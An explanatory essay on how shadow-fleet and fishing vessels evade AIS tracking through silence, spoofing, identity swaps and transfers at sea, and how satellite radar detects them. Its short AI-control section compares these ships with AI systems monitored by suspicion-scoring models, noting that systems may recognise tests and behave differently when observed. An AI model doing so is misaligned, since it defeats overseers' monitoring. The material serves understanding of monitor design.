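# What dark-vessel detection teaches about monitors facing deliberately evasive targets

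## What is a dark vessel, and what does it have in common with a monitored AI system?

In December 2025, while US forces were pursuing it, the Bella 1, an oil tanker under US sanctions, stopped broadcasting its position in the waters of Antigua and Barbuda and disappeared from public tracking maps. CSIS's *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets* uses tracking data to show that it reappeared near the Azores on 30 December under the name Marinera and with a new radio identity. The US Coast Guard seized it in the North Atlantic on 7 January 2026.

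A dark vessel is a ship that does not appear in public data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio transponder system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. Some dark vessels fish illegally or carry sanctioned oil, but many do neither. Coast guards, fisheries officers and commercial analysts try to pick out the illicit ships, largely with satellites, and the crews of those ships know they are being looked for. AI developers face a similar problem when they monitor a system that may behave differently because it is monitored.

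### AIS and what became of it

AIS dates from the 1990s and was designed to complement ships' radar in preventing collisions. Each ship's transceiver sends short radio messages that any other ship in range can pick up. The messages contain the ship's name, call sign, dimensions, position, speed and course, along with voyage details such as draught and destination, according to IMCS Network's *Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2023), an explainer for fisheries officers. A large ship at speed transmits every two to ten seconds at 12.5 watts. The cheaper units on small boats transmit at 2 watts about every thirty seconds, and do not transmit if they find no free slot on the channel.

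The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, made AIS compulsory through SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. The rule covers ships of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. It took full effect at the end of 2004. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, ships that carry AIS must keep it on "at all times", except where international agreements or rules protect navigational information.

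Most fishing boats fall outside this mandate. Many are too small, and the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2025) explains in *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* that SOLAS also lets each flag state, meaning the country of registry, decide how far the equipment rules apply to fishing vessels. Some states go well beyond the international minimum. The United States requires AIS on commercial vessels of 65 feet or longer, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Global Fishing Vessel Tracking*, though many American fishing boats are still not covered.

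Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps fishing from satellite data, estimates in *Considerations when using automatic identification system (AIS) data* that only 2 percent of the world's roughly 2.9 million fishing vessels carry AIS. Those vessels do more than half of the commercial fishing beyond 100 nautical miles from shore, and as much as 80 percent of the fishing on the high seas. Vessel size explains much of this uneven coverage. According to figures that IMCS Network reproduces, AIS captures up to about 85 percent of the fishing by boats longer than 24 metres, under 20 percent for boats of 12 to 24 metres, and less than 0.4 percent for smaller boats.

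AIS was not designed for watching the oceans. Its signals travel by line of sight, so a receiver on the coast picks up ships only 10 to 100 nautical miles out. Satellites in low orbit turned out to be able to receive the same signals, and companies and governments launched enough of them to follow ships in mid-ocean. More than 400,000 devices now broadcast each year, and anyone can look ships up online. In December 2004, the month the IMO's AIS carriage rule took full effect, its Maritime Safety Committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports, but publication went ahead.

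This changed the crew's incentives without changing the equipment. Broadcasting helps other ships avoid a collision, but it now also lets strangers follow the ship. The crew still enters the ship's identity by hand, and the master can switch off the transceiver or turn down its power.

Fisheries authorities have a separate system that is harder to defeat. A vessel monitoring system (VMS) sends encrypted position reports to the government, usually every one to four hours, and the unit repeats each report until the receiver acknowledges it. Regulators typically require certified installation, and often visible security features that reveal tampering. The US government's *Vessel Monitoring System Program* describes the reports as substantial evidence for prosecution. Historically, only regulators had access to VMS data, but several countries have since made theirs public, as Global Fishing Watch's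 *What is VMS?* notes.

A vessel is dark to a particular observer, and it matters which one, because a boat can be missing from the public map while its own government follows it hour by hour. This happens routinely at Dutch Harbor in Alaska, where regulators track the fisheries very closely. Global Fishing Watch observed boats there switching off AIS as they left port and reappearing when they returned a few weeks later.

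### Two identity numbers

AIS messages can carry two numbers that identify the ship. One is the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit number for the ship's radio equipment. Its first three digits indicate the flag state. If they fall outside the range 201 to 775, the ship is probably transmitting the number improperly, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Obtaining and Registering an MMSI*. A ship that changes flag must get a new MMSI.

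The IMO number, by contrast, is tied to the hull. It has seven digits and stays the same for the ship's life, even if its name, flag or owner changes, and shipowners must mark it permanently on the hull or superstructure. IMO introduced the scheme in 1987, partly to hinder fraud. The number is compulsory for cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage and passenger ships of at least 100. Fishing vessels can obtain one, in some cases down to 12 metres long, and some regional fisheries bodies require one.

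The difference matters most for ships that re-register often. Staalesen (2026) reported in *Shadow tanker involved in 'deceptive, high-risk practices' enters Norwegian Arctic waters* that the tanker Vayu 1 changed flag nine times in three years. Under the rules, that means nine new MMSIs and one unchanged IMO number. The Bella 1 had a new name and a new MMSI by the time it was captured, but The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Seizes Fugitive Tanker After Transatlantic Chase* (2026) could still list both names under IMO 9230880. The IMO number is permanent for the hull and in the registry, but the ship broadcasts whatever number someone on board has typed in.

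### Three meanings of "dark"

The word "dark" suggests concealment, which misleads much loose reporting. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared satellite images with AIS records and found that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. They prefer the phrase "not publicly tracked" and give largely unrelated reasons for a ship's absence.

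A vessel may be dark because its crew is hiding it, either by switching off the AIS transponder or by broadcasting false information. A tanker that US forces seized off Venezuela had earlier transmitted a position off Guyana, according to Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear*. Other vessels, including most of the world's fishing boats, are not required to broadcast. Still others broadcast correctly, but no receiver records the message. A satellite passes over a given spot for only ten to twenty minutes at a time, and in crowded waters the signals interfere with one another. Paolo and colleagues suspect that poor reception explains why many cargo ships and tankers in Asia seemed silent. In all these cases, the ship looks the same on a radar image, a bright spot with no matching AIS record.

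"Dark fleet" has yet another meaning. Writers use it interchangeably with "shadow fleet" for tankers that carry sanctioned oil under obscure ownership, insurance and flags. In December 2023 the IMO's assembly adopted a resolution against such ships. Lloyd's List's *IMO assembly adopts 'dark fleet' resolution to tackle 'illegal operations'* reported that Iran and Russia objected. The resolution's broad definition includes ships that evade safety rules, inspections and insurance costs as well as sanctions, and it lists improperly switching off AIS as one of several signs.

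Estimates of the fleet's size vary because the category is loosely defined. Woon and Ong (2025), in *CIL Guide to Tracking Ships in the Dark Fleet*, put it at 600 to 1,400 ships, while FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 1,000, or 15 to 20 percent of the world's tankers. The preprint *Shadow Fleets* (2025) attributes about 10 percent of seaborne oil transport to the fleet. These figures measure different things, and all of them are rough.

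The same preprint distinguishes "dark" fleets, whose crews disable AIS, from "gray" fleets, which generally leave it on and rely on legal loopholes and falsified data. A shadow-fleet tanker may therefore be visible on AIS tracking maps, while the typical dark vessel is a fishing boat that has nothing to do with sanctions. Woon and Ong conclude that each maritime administration has to choose its own criteria for which ships to watch. That seems right, and it means that a count of "dark vessels" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

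### Why crews go dark on purpose

Illegal fishing is the best-studied motive. Officials speak of "illegal, unreported and unregulated" fishing, which ranges from poaching in another country's waters to leaving catches out of the records. Global Fishing Watch and its research partners found that fishing crews disabled AIS more often near the edges of foreign exclusive economic zones, the belts up to 200 nautical miles wide in which coastal states control fishing. Disabling was also common near refrigerated cargo ships that collect catch at sea. Both patterns, described in Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*, are consistent with illegal fishing but don't prove it in any single case.

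Tankers usually turn off their transponders to evade sanctions. If a crew loads or transfers oil with the transponder off, buyers and insurers have no public record of where the cargo came from. CSIS counted at least 17 times that the Bella 1 stopped transmitting in Iranian waters during 2025. It judged the pattern consistent with transfers to other ships, but said only satellite imagery could confirm them.

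Other crews have reasons that a coast guard might accept. Fishing crews hide good grounds from competitors, and the Global Fishing Watch analysis found more AIS disabling, especially by trawlers, where high chlorophyll levels suggested plenty of fish. Some regulations let crews switch off AIS in waters with pirates, and war creates the same need for security. Sharma (2026) writes in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* that the main question about the tankers that went silent in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is why each did so, and whether its operator can later prove that the motive was security.

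Switching off AIS is also often lawful. The SOLAS duty to keep it on applies only to ships that SOLAS covers. For fishing vessels outside SOLAS, Global Fishing Watch considers disabling AIS generally not illegal in itself, whatever the crew does while it is off. A gap in the data is therefore much stronger evidence in some cases than in others.

### How to score a monitor

Four measures describe how well a monitor handles such evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 ships cross a stretch of sea in a month, 100 of them are doing something illegal, and a monitor flags some ships for inspection.

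| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are real targets, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real targets that the monitor finds, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 575, or about 14 percent.

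The monitor catches four offenders in five and wrongly flags only one innocent ship in twenty, but six of every seven inspections are still wasted because the base rate of offenders is so low. If only 10 of the 10,000 ships were offenders, the same monitor would produce 8 correct flags and about 500 false ones, for a precision under 2 percent. Recall is hard to measure outside an invented table, because calculating it requires counting the offenders the monitor missed (the 20 in the "not flagged" column), and nobody has a list of them.

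### Monitors of AI systems

An AI monitor is a program or person that reviews an AI system's actions, outputs or reasoning for signs of harm. The monitor is often another AI model. For example, a company might let an AI agent change code on its servers while a second model reads each command and scores it for suspicion. The software then blocks commands that score above a threshold or sends them to an engineer. All four measures apply here, with commands in place of ships. Recall is the share of harmful commands that the monitor flags, and precision falls when harmful commands are rare, as it does when dark vessels are rare.

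Such monitors are part of AI control, the attempt to keep the use of an AI system safe even if the system is trying to evade its overseers. Engineers who work on AI control combine monitors with limits on what the system is allowed to access and human checks on what it produces. They plan for the possibility that a particular system has hostile aims without having to believe that it does, much as a bank designs its procedures to guard against a dishonest teller.

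A patrol aircraft can miss icebergs or mistake them for ships, but icebergs don't change course because of the aircraft, as ships' masters do. Masters know roughly what coast guards and satellites can see, since much of this information is public, and they can choose where and when to stop broadcasting their position. An AI system may likewise have information about its monitors from its training text or instructions, and some systems can recognise that they are probably being tested. A system's behaviour can then depend on whether it appears to be observed. Because targets in both settings may know they are watched and act on that knowledge, the cases used to estimate a monitor's recall may come mostly from targets that hid badly or did not try to hide.

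## How do ships hide from monitoring systems?

Crews hide from monitoring systems in four main ways. They can switch off the transponder, which requires nothing extra. They can broadcast a false position, which takes some equipment, or use another ship's identity, which takes an identification number that will pass a quick lookup and sometimes means repainting the ship. They can also transfer cargo at sea, which takes a second ship with a willing crew. Evaders often combine several of these methods on one voyage.

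### Falling silent

The master can switch off the transponder at any time, and there are also cruder ways to stop the signal. At the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, US Coast Guard specialists described what boarding teams found on shadow-fleet ships. In the simplest cases, the crew could stop the signal by obstructing the antenna. BlackSeaNews covered the talk in *Берегова охорона США розкрила деталі того, як «тіньовий флот» РФ приховує*.

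On a tracking map, the ship's track ends. A casual viewer may conclude that no ship is there, but an experienced analyst is more likely to assume that the ship sailed out of receiver range and stayed on course, which is often a reasonable guess.

The times and places at which a ship goes silent and reappears limit where it can have gone in between. A tanker that makes 12 knots covers 288 nautical miles a day. If it reappears after ten days at the spot where it vanished, it could have called at any port within about 1,400 nautical miles, though any time spent loading reduces that range. That is a large area, but it may contain only a few ports that export sanctioned oil.

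Changes in a ship's draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline, can narrow the possibilities further. Lloyd's List's *Tankers mask Russian port calls as sanctions pressure rises* describes three tankers that waited without cargo for more than a week off the Russian port of Novorossiysk. They then left for Turkey, signalling that they were loaded, although their AIS tracks showed no port call and no transfer from another ship. If the ships really were loaded, the tracks must have been incomplete or false. However, this evidence depends on the crew, who enter the draught by hand and could leave the old figure in place.

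Some ships stop transmitting and stay where they are. UN investigators monitoring sanctions on North Korea named Sansha Bay, on China's Fujian coast, as the most prominent place in Chinese waters for transferring oil bound for North Korea. Ships there often sit at anchor without transmitting. Windward, a maritime analytics company that supplied data to the investigators, recorded the loss of ships' signals in the bay while satellite images showed the ships anchored where analysts had assumed they were.

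Accidents can also reveal where a hidden ship is. The tanker Aframax Rio, which is under Ukrainian sanctions, had been missing from tracking services for weeks when it caught fire near Sochi on 6 October 2026, as The Insider's *Oil tanker linked to Russia's "shadow fleet" catches fire near Sochi* (2026) reported.

### Broadcasting a false position

Large ships are supposed to broadcast every few seconds, so a monitor can detect when one goes silent. A false report leaves no gap, and if the position is plausible, nobody has a reason to check it. Software that alerts when a signal stops will therefore catch a ship that goes silent but miss one that invents its route. This difference matters for any monitor that relies on what its targets report about themselves.

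False reporting does not always hide a ship better than silence. Silence only stands out where reception is good and the ship normally broadcasts, so it means little for the many fishing boats that have no AIS. A false report is also harder to explain away once somebody checks it. A crew can blame silence on failed equipment or fear of pirates, but a detailed voyage that never took place is difficult to report by accident.

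Sending a false position is not technically demanding. A transponder broadcasts whatever position its satellite-navigation receiver or an attached computer supplies, and nothing in the AIS message proves that the position is true. The Coast Guard specialists reported tankers with several transponders that crews could switch between, along with equipment and programs for sending false coordinates. They also photographed screens around antennas, which probably blocked genuine GPS signals. Some AIS transmitters have a built-in spoofing mode, and Global Fishing Watch (2023) suggested that the spread of these devices may explain why false tracks had become more common, especially among tankers.

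Global Fishing Watch reported on four tankers, the Ginza, Tivy Gold, Katsuyama and Loura B, that entered the Black Sea between January and April 2023. Soon after passing the Bosphorus, the strait at Istanbul, each began to broadcast positions in the western part of the sea, near Bulgaria and Romania. At least three of them were about 400 miles away, near Russian ports, while AIS showed them idling off two European Union countries. The Ginza alone sent more than 12,000 false positions between 18 January and 5 March.

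The false tracks had several flaws. Radar satellite images repeatedly showed no ships at the reported positions; the Tivy Gold was missing from eleven of them. Antennas on the Russian side of the sea picked up some of the broadcasts, although AIS messages rarely reach a shore station more than 50 nautical miles away. The tracks also repeated identical segments, and ships supposedly at anchor did not drift as real ships do. On 25 March the Tivy Gold's track jumped 400 miles from the Bulgarian coast to the dock at Taman, in Russia, where the real ship was just arriving. Two days later the track jumped back. Global Fishing Watch could only guess at the reason, perhaps a software lapse or an order from the port.

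The Loura B may have been loading Russian oil, but the other three tankers went to a berth for exporting sunflower oil, and port records in India show that the Katsuyama delivered 34,500 metric tons of it. Global Fishing Watch pointed to allegations that Russian occupiers had taken Ukrainian sunflower crops. The evidence that the crews falsified their positions is strong, but Global Fishing Watch did not establish why they did so.

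A false position can be simple. The tanker that US forces seized off Venezuela appeared to drift in Guyana's waters from 27 October to 8 December 2025. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) notes that The New York Times had imagery of the ship at Venezuela's Jose oil terminal on 18 November. Tankers commonly drift while waiting for orders, which probably made the false position believable.

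Lloyd's List Intelligence reports in *Why Better AIS Data is Necessary When Monitoring Activity off Malaysia's Coast* (2026) that more than 50 shadow-fleet vessels a month falsify their AIS signals off Malaysia, a hub for transfers of Iranian crude oil bound for China. Some do so for a few hours, but the tanker Lafit did so for nearly three weeks. Many of the false tracks are simplistic, showing ships moving in perfect circles or back and forth along a straight line. Lloyd's List Intelligence sells detection services, and its figure includes only the ships whose deception its analysts recognised.

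### The Pirop's two positions

On 27 August 2026 the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop broadcast two positions at once, one near the Bosphorus and the other about 800 km away on the Turkish coast. The Financial Times reported the case in October. Turkey had required ships passing through the strait to transmit their location, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), citing the newspaper. Some tankers responded by briefly sending their real position during the passage while continuing to broadcast the false one.

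The Pirop was not alone. Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea that used identical devices to send false coordinates, and six of them showed two positions at once. h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026) adds that the false positions all froze at 08:13 UTC and then repeated exactly, without the small movements of a real ship. Ollie Ballinger, a specialist in tracking the shadow fleet, took this uniformity as a sign of a coordinated scheme.

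Showing two positions at once does little to hide a ship from anyone who receives both, since at least one must be false. The tactic may have been meant for other observers. Ukraine said in late September that it had struck more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks, and Bridget Diakun of Lloyd's List Intelligence thought the behaviour was probably part of a wider Russian effort to protect its ships from such attacks and from European enforcement. She said it was new among the sanctioned tankers working in the area.

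### Borrowing another ship's identity

A ship can also report its true position but a false identity. The monitoring system then records an unbroken, physically possible track for a ship with a clean record, while the sanctioned tanker that made the track appears to be somewhere else. Because the track is real, tests for impossible tracks don't detect the deception.

A ship may broadcast the IMO number of a vessel that has been scrapped or has left the register. A tanker in the English Channel did this in January 2026. Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, called it a "zombie ship" in remarks quoted in RUSI's *'Zombie' oil tanker sails in Channel as fears of Russian retaliation grow* (2026).

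Other crews are less careful to choose an identity that matches their ship. The Izumo, a tanker that can carry about 150,000 tons, last used its own IMO number in February 2025, some months after the US Treasury sanctioned it. Lloyd's List traced it to a new identity with the IMO number of a Chinese tug, the Feng Shou Xiao Niu. Another sanctioned tanker, the Tia, was using an invented number. Checking the ship registry exposes both disguises, but the accompanying changes of name, flag and radio number still make it difficult to work out which ship is behind the new identity.

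The most thorough method is vessel identity laundering, in which a ship with a record of violations acquires an identity that seems to have none. C4ADS (2021), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, documented two cases from the North Korean fuel trade. The Kingsway, which the UN Security Council had sanctioned for a transfer with a North Korean tanker, became the Apex, also known as the Shun Fa, in late 2018. The Subblic became the Hai Zhou 168 in mid-2019. Both ended up with different IMO numbers, even though the number is meant to stay with the hull for life. C4ADS showed how investigators can detect such changes with registration records, AIS data and satellite images.

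In September 2026 the i Paper described "handshakes" near the British Isles, in which a tanker carrying sanctioned Russian oil temporarily swaps identities with a fishing vessel (reposted in FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water*, 2026). The tanker drifts towards the fishing vessel, the two briefly cross paths, and each leaves broadcasting the other's identification number, flag, and ports of departure and arrival. According to Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, they often meet again later to swap back.

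A handshake, in which two ships meet and swap AIS identities, avoids several weaknesses of ordinary identity theft. Neither ship disappears from the map, no scrapped vessel's identity is reused, and no identity appears in two places. AIS shows only two continuous tracks that cross. But if a tanker swaps with a fishing boat, a satellite image of a very long hull where AIS reports the fishing boat would reveal the swap. The meeting is also on record, and may look odd if the same two ships meet again.

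The handshake method requires the fishing crew's cooperation, which suggests that Russia may be directing a second fleet of trawlers to work alongside the tankers. Even law enforcement agencies are unsure who commands these boats, and the public evidence for handshakes is mainly experts' descriptions. The general increase in AIS manipulation north of Scotland and west of Ireland, as tankers avoid the Channel, is better established. Saiz Erausquin describes this increase in RUSI's *The imitation game* (2026) and says the aim is "to confuse the trackers".

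### Transferring cargo at sea

Ships can hide themselves by stopping their broadcasts, reporting false positions or using another ship's identity. They can also hide where cargo came from by transferring it between ships at sea, which can work even if a monitor tracks every ship correctly.

Suppose tanker A, which is under sanctions, loads crude at a Russian port and sails to the Gulf of Oman. Tanker B, which is not under sanctions, comes alongside, and the crews pump the oil across. A goes back to Russia for more, and B sails to India. If both ships broadcast truthfully throughout, AIS shows one voyage between Russia and Oman and another between Oman and India, but not the oil changing ships. An official in India who looks up B finds no visit to a Russian port, and B's papers may name another origin for the oil.

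Two ships whose tracks stay side by side for hours have probably moved something between them. If tanker A has passed oil to tanker B, A should float higher afterwards and B lower. But many transfers are legitimate, and ships also meet at sea to take on fuel or supplies. Tracing the oil becomes harder if B passes it to a third tanker or mixes it with another cargo, because the investigator then has to identify every step correctly. With a hypothetical 80 percent chance of identifying each transfer correctly, the chance of getting three in a row right is about 51 percent.

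Crews moving sanctioned oil also tend to hide the meetings where they transfer it between ships. According to Windward, North Korean ships and their partners have met at dusk and dawn and shortened their transfers, in addition to falsifying their AIS data.

Ships can combine these methods, as two tankers did during a transfer in the Gulf of Oman in July 2024. The supertanker Oxis took on about 1 million barrels of Russian crude from a tanker belonging to Sovcomflot, the Russian state shipping company. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the delivering ship was either the Bratsk or the Belgorod, both under US sanctions. Each had loaded at Novorossiysk, broadcast normally while crossing the Indian Ocean and stopped broadcasting south of India in June. During the transfer, the Oxis broadcast a false position at anchor near the Iranian oil terminal at Jask, about 100 miles from where the ships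 met.

Satellite images showed no ship at the anchorage, but two tankers side by side in the middle of the gulf. The false signal was also suspiciously steady, with more than 1,400 reported positions over almost two weeks, all less than a metre apart.

Analysts at TankerTrackers.com could tell from the images that either the Bratsk or the Belgorod had delivered the oil, but not which one. The two ships have the same dimensions, reddish-orange decks and indistinguishable pipework. A few days after the transfer, the Belgorod reappeared on AIS, apparently empty and heading towards the Red Sea, while the Bratsk stayed off AIS. That makes it more likely, but not certain, that the Belgorod delivered the oil.

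A similar meeting took place in the same waters one late February. The tanker Prisma broadcast a false position off Duqm, in southern Oman, while it exchanged oil with the Rozmarine, which was not broadcasting its position. Maritime Optima's *Russian Spoofing in the Gulf of Oman has Become More Advanced*, which summarises an analysis by Lloyd's List, explains that such transfers let the tanker without sanctions deliver to India or China while the sanctioned one quickly returns to Russia to reload. Buyers have less reason to fear penalties, though each extra transfer adds to the cost of delivery.

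Fishing fleets do something similar, usually with a refrigerated cargo ship in place of the second tanker. The carrier collects catch from several fishing boats and lands all of it at once, while the boats keep fishing. This is often legal and saves fuel, but the port inspector sees the carrier and not the boats that caught the fish. If one boat has been poaching, its catch may be in the same hold as everyone else's, and the inspector has to rely largely on paperwork to tell them apart. Tracking the carrier accurately does not solve this, because its track shows where it met the boats and not where they had been fishing.

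### The New Konk

The New Konk, a tanker in the North Korean oil trade, used all four methods within about four years. *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) reconstructs its history. A Japanese yard built the ship in 1991, and South Korean firms had once operated it as the Woo Bong.

The New Konk first drew suspicion when it passed oil at sea to another ship, the Vifine, as shown in a photograph from 19 June 2019. The transfer alarmed the UN panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. The companies that owned the two ships shared an address in Hong Kong. The New Konk went on to take oil regularly from supply ships at sea, and the oil ended up in North Korean ports.

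In October 2019 the crew of the New Konk stopped broadcasting the ship's own IMO and MMSI numbers. By 2020 the ship was sailing in the East China Sea with the MMSI of the Mouson 328, another tanker in the same trade. The real Mouson 328 had taken a different identity, so a monitor looking for one identity in two places would not have detected the swap. OpenSanctions, a public database, records that the Mouson 328 used fraudulent documents and a new IMO number to register as the Cherry 19 and later as the Smooth Sea 29.

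In August 2020 the UN panel used satellite images to identify a ship that had the New Konk's shape and dimensions but was broadcasting as the Mouson 328. The two tankers look very similar, which helped the disguise and also makes a match from satellite images less certain than reading the number on the hull.

The New Konk then visited the Fujian Yihe Shipyard in eastern China. It arrived with a red deck and left with a green deck, the new name F.Lonline and yet another MMSI. Hastings and colleagues date the visit to late 2020, although the captions on their two satellite images give March and April. Repainting can mislead an analyst looking for a red deck, but it failed here because satellites had photographed the ship before and after the change.

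In September 2021 the ship used another identity, the MMSI of the Leo, a tanker registered in Belize. Late that year the New Konk and another tanker, the Unica, were transmitting near two supply ships when all four signals disappeared. OpenSanctions notes that the two tankers resumed broadcasting on their way towards North Korean waters and then went silent again, which strongly suggests a transfer followed by a delivery.

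One night in April 2023, the New Konk stopped transmitting its signal in the East China Sea. Ten days later the signal reappeared off the coast of southern China, although the ship had not travelled there. Hastings and colleagues had found the ship by satellite in its original location, and their image from 8 April shows it in Sansha Bay, preparing to deliver sanctioned oil.

Windward's summary of the UN panel's findings also describes this deception. That month the New Konk, under a fraudulent identity, seemed to be sailing in the Taiwan Strait, while satellite images showed a "candidate vessel" in North Korea's exclusive economic zone that may have been transferring oil. The two accounts are consistent if the ship left Sansha Bay for North Korea while the false voyage continued. The panel was right to be cautious, because it was again matching a ship by its appearance.

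The false voyage also made the ten-day gap in the ship's signal look less important. If the signal had reappeared where it stopped, investigators would have wondered what the ship had done in the meantime. Because it reappeared off southern China, the ship seemed to have spent those days sailing there, and without the satellite images investigators might have believed it.

The New Konk broke down in the second half of 2023 and was last known to be at a mooring in North Korean waters, awaiting repairs. A signal with its IMO number appeared in the South China Sea in June 2025. According to *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, reprinted in The News Minute, the signal almost certainly came from another ship using the New Konk's number with a fraudulent MMSI.

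## How does a monitor find a ship that is silent or reports falsely?

Satellite images exposed the New Konk's false voyage. Most detection methods likewise compare what a ship reports with data its crew did not supply, and look for discrepancies.

*A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* distinguishes cooperative from non-cooperative systems. Cooperative systems, such as AIS and VMS, rely on ships to report their own identity and position. Non-cooperative systems use radar and optical sensors to detect ships against the sea. They give the monitor an independent channel, meaning a source of data about the target that the target does not control.

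Some channels are more independent of the target than others. A coast guard may own the camera on the shore, but *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, points out that the camera can only classify a vessel by its appearance, which an attacker can change. Radar tracks the vessel's movement and is harder to fool with paint, because a crew cannot easily stop a steel hull from reflecting the signal. However, radar does not show the vessel's type.

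### Finding a hull on a radar image

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) satellites send microwave pulses to the sea and record the echoes. Calm water reflects most of a pulse away from the satellite, while a steel ship sends much of it back and shows up as a bright spot, even at night or through cloud. For their global map of untracked vessels, Paolo and colleagues searched 753,030 images from the European Space Agency's two Sentinel-1 satellites.

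A fixed brightness limit would work badly, because a rough sea is itself bright. The program therefore compares each pixel with the water around it. It takes a square ring of sea surrounding the pixel, calculates the ring's mean brightness μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how much the brightness varies), and flags the pixel if its own brightness x satisfies

x > μ + nσ

where n sets how strict the test is. Engineers call this a constant false alarm rate detector, since the threshold moves with the background to keep the rate of false flags roughly steady.

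In an invented example, the surrounding sea has a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and n is 22. The threshold is 100 + 22 × 10 = 320, so the program flags a ship's pixel with a brightness of 350 and ignores a pixel of 250. If the wind then raises the mean to 150 and the standard deviation to 20, the threshold becomes 590 and the program misses the same ship, whose pixel is still at 350.

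Requiring 22 standard deviations is reasonable because the images contain about 540 trillion pixels. A test that wrongly flagged one pixel in a billion would still produce half a million false ships.

Paolo and colleagues adjusted n until the program found 60 percent of the ships between 15 and 20 metres long that were broadcasting on AIS. The brightness statistics of the images differed between the two satellites and drifted over time, so they recalibrated n for five periods. For one satellite it rose from 14 in 2016 to 22 in 2020 and 2021, and for the other from 18 in late 2016 to 24. If they had kept one value, a change in the images could have been mistaken for a change in the number of ships.

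A bright pixel may also be a rock, an oil platform or noise. The second stage is a neural network, a program that learns to recognise objects from labelled examples. It takes an 80-by-80-pixel image of each flagged object and estimates the probability that something is really there and its length. Experts labelled about 12,000 images for training and testing, and the network classified 97.5 percent of the test images correctly. Its length estimates had a root-mean-square error of 21.9 metres, which is tolerable for a 250-metre tanker but about the length of a small trawler. The labelled images came from radar detections that matched AIS broadcasts, so the network learned mostly from ships that were not hiding.

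Another network sorts the ships into fishing and non-fishing vessels. It uses each ship's estimated length and maps of the surrounding 100 kilometres or so, which show water depth, temperature, distance from port and typical traffic. It classified 90.5 percent of test cases correctly, but its answer depends heavily on where the ship is.

Some false detections have to be handled separately. Very bright ships produce "ghosts", fainter copies a few kilometres away, and the researchers removed about 120,000 of these. Fast cars on coastal highways can appear in the water more than a kilometre from the road, because radar processing displaces moving objects. To remove platforms and wind turbines, the researchers also deleted anything that stayed in the same place across several images. This also removed ships anchored for a long time, which could include tankers waiting silently in a place like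 Sansha Bay.

### Matching hulls to broadcasts

The program then has to determine which of the detected ships were broadcasting. A radar image captures one instant, but the closest AIS position for a ship may have been recorded minutes or hours before or after it. Assuming that the ship sailed straight on from its last position gives a poor estimate of where it was if it turned.

Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, developed the method that the global study later adapted. They searched a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, for examples of how ships move. For instance, they found every case in which a tugboat travelling at 10 knots reported its position again ten minutes later. On a straight course, the tug would have reached a point 3.1 kilometres ahead. They plotted where each tug actually was relative to that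 point, which gave them a map of how likely a tug was to be at any given spot. They made 1,296 such maps, one for each combination of six vessel types, six speeds and 36 time intervals.

Most ships have one AIS position before the image and one after it, so each has two maps. If the gaps between these positions and the image are long, the program multiplies the maps, which favours places the ship could have reached from the first position and left in time to reach the second. If the nearest position is within ten minutes of the image, the program averages the maps, because they contain nearly the same information and multiplying would count it twice.

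Paolo and colleagues then score every plausible pairing of a broadcast and a hull:

score = p × L_detect × L_match

Here p is the value of the probability map at the hull's location, in ships per square kilometre. L_detect is the chance that the radar would have detected the broadcasting ship, given its length, its distance from other ships and the probability that it was inside the image. L_match measures how well the ship's recorded length agrees with the length on the radar image.

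In an invented example, a 200-metre hull has two broadcasting ships nearby. Ship A is 190 metres long, with p = 0.02, L_detect = 0.9 and L_match = 0.8, for a score of 0.0144. Ship B is a 30-metre trawler whose broadcasts put it closer to the hull, with p = 0.03. Its L_detect is 0.7, but its L_match is only 0.0001, for a score of 0.0000021. The program pairs the hull with ship A. It accepts the highest-scoring pair in the whole image first, sets that pair aside, and repeats with the rest.

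If ship A had not been there, the program would have had to check B's score against a threshold. A threshold that is too strict labels broadcasting ships as dark, and one that is too lenient matches dark ships to other ships' broadcasts. Paolo and colleagues added up each broadcasting ship's probability of being detected by radar, which gave an expected 17 million detections, and chose the threshold that produced the same number of matches. This was 0.0000074, so ship B would fail and the hull would count as dark. In principle, the length factor could in this way expose a tanker that had swapped identities with a trawler.

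The split between tracked and dark ships therefore depends on the estimate of 17 million. If that estimate were 5 percent too high, about 850,000 detections would wrongly count as publicly tracked.

Kroodsma and colleagues could see how much the threshold mattered in a smaller sample of 24 radar images. The images showed 493 ships in tuna-fishing grounds north of Madagascar and in the central Pacific.

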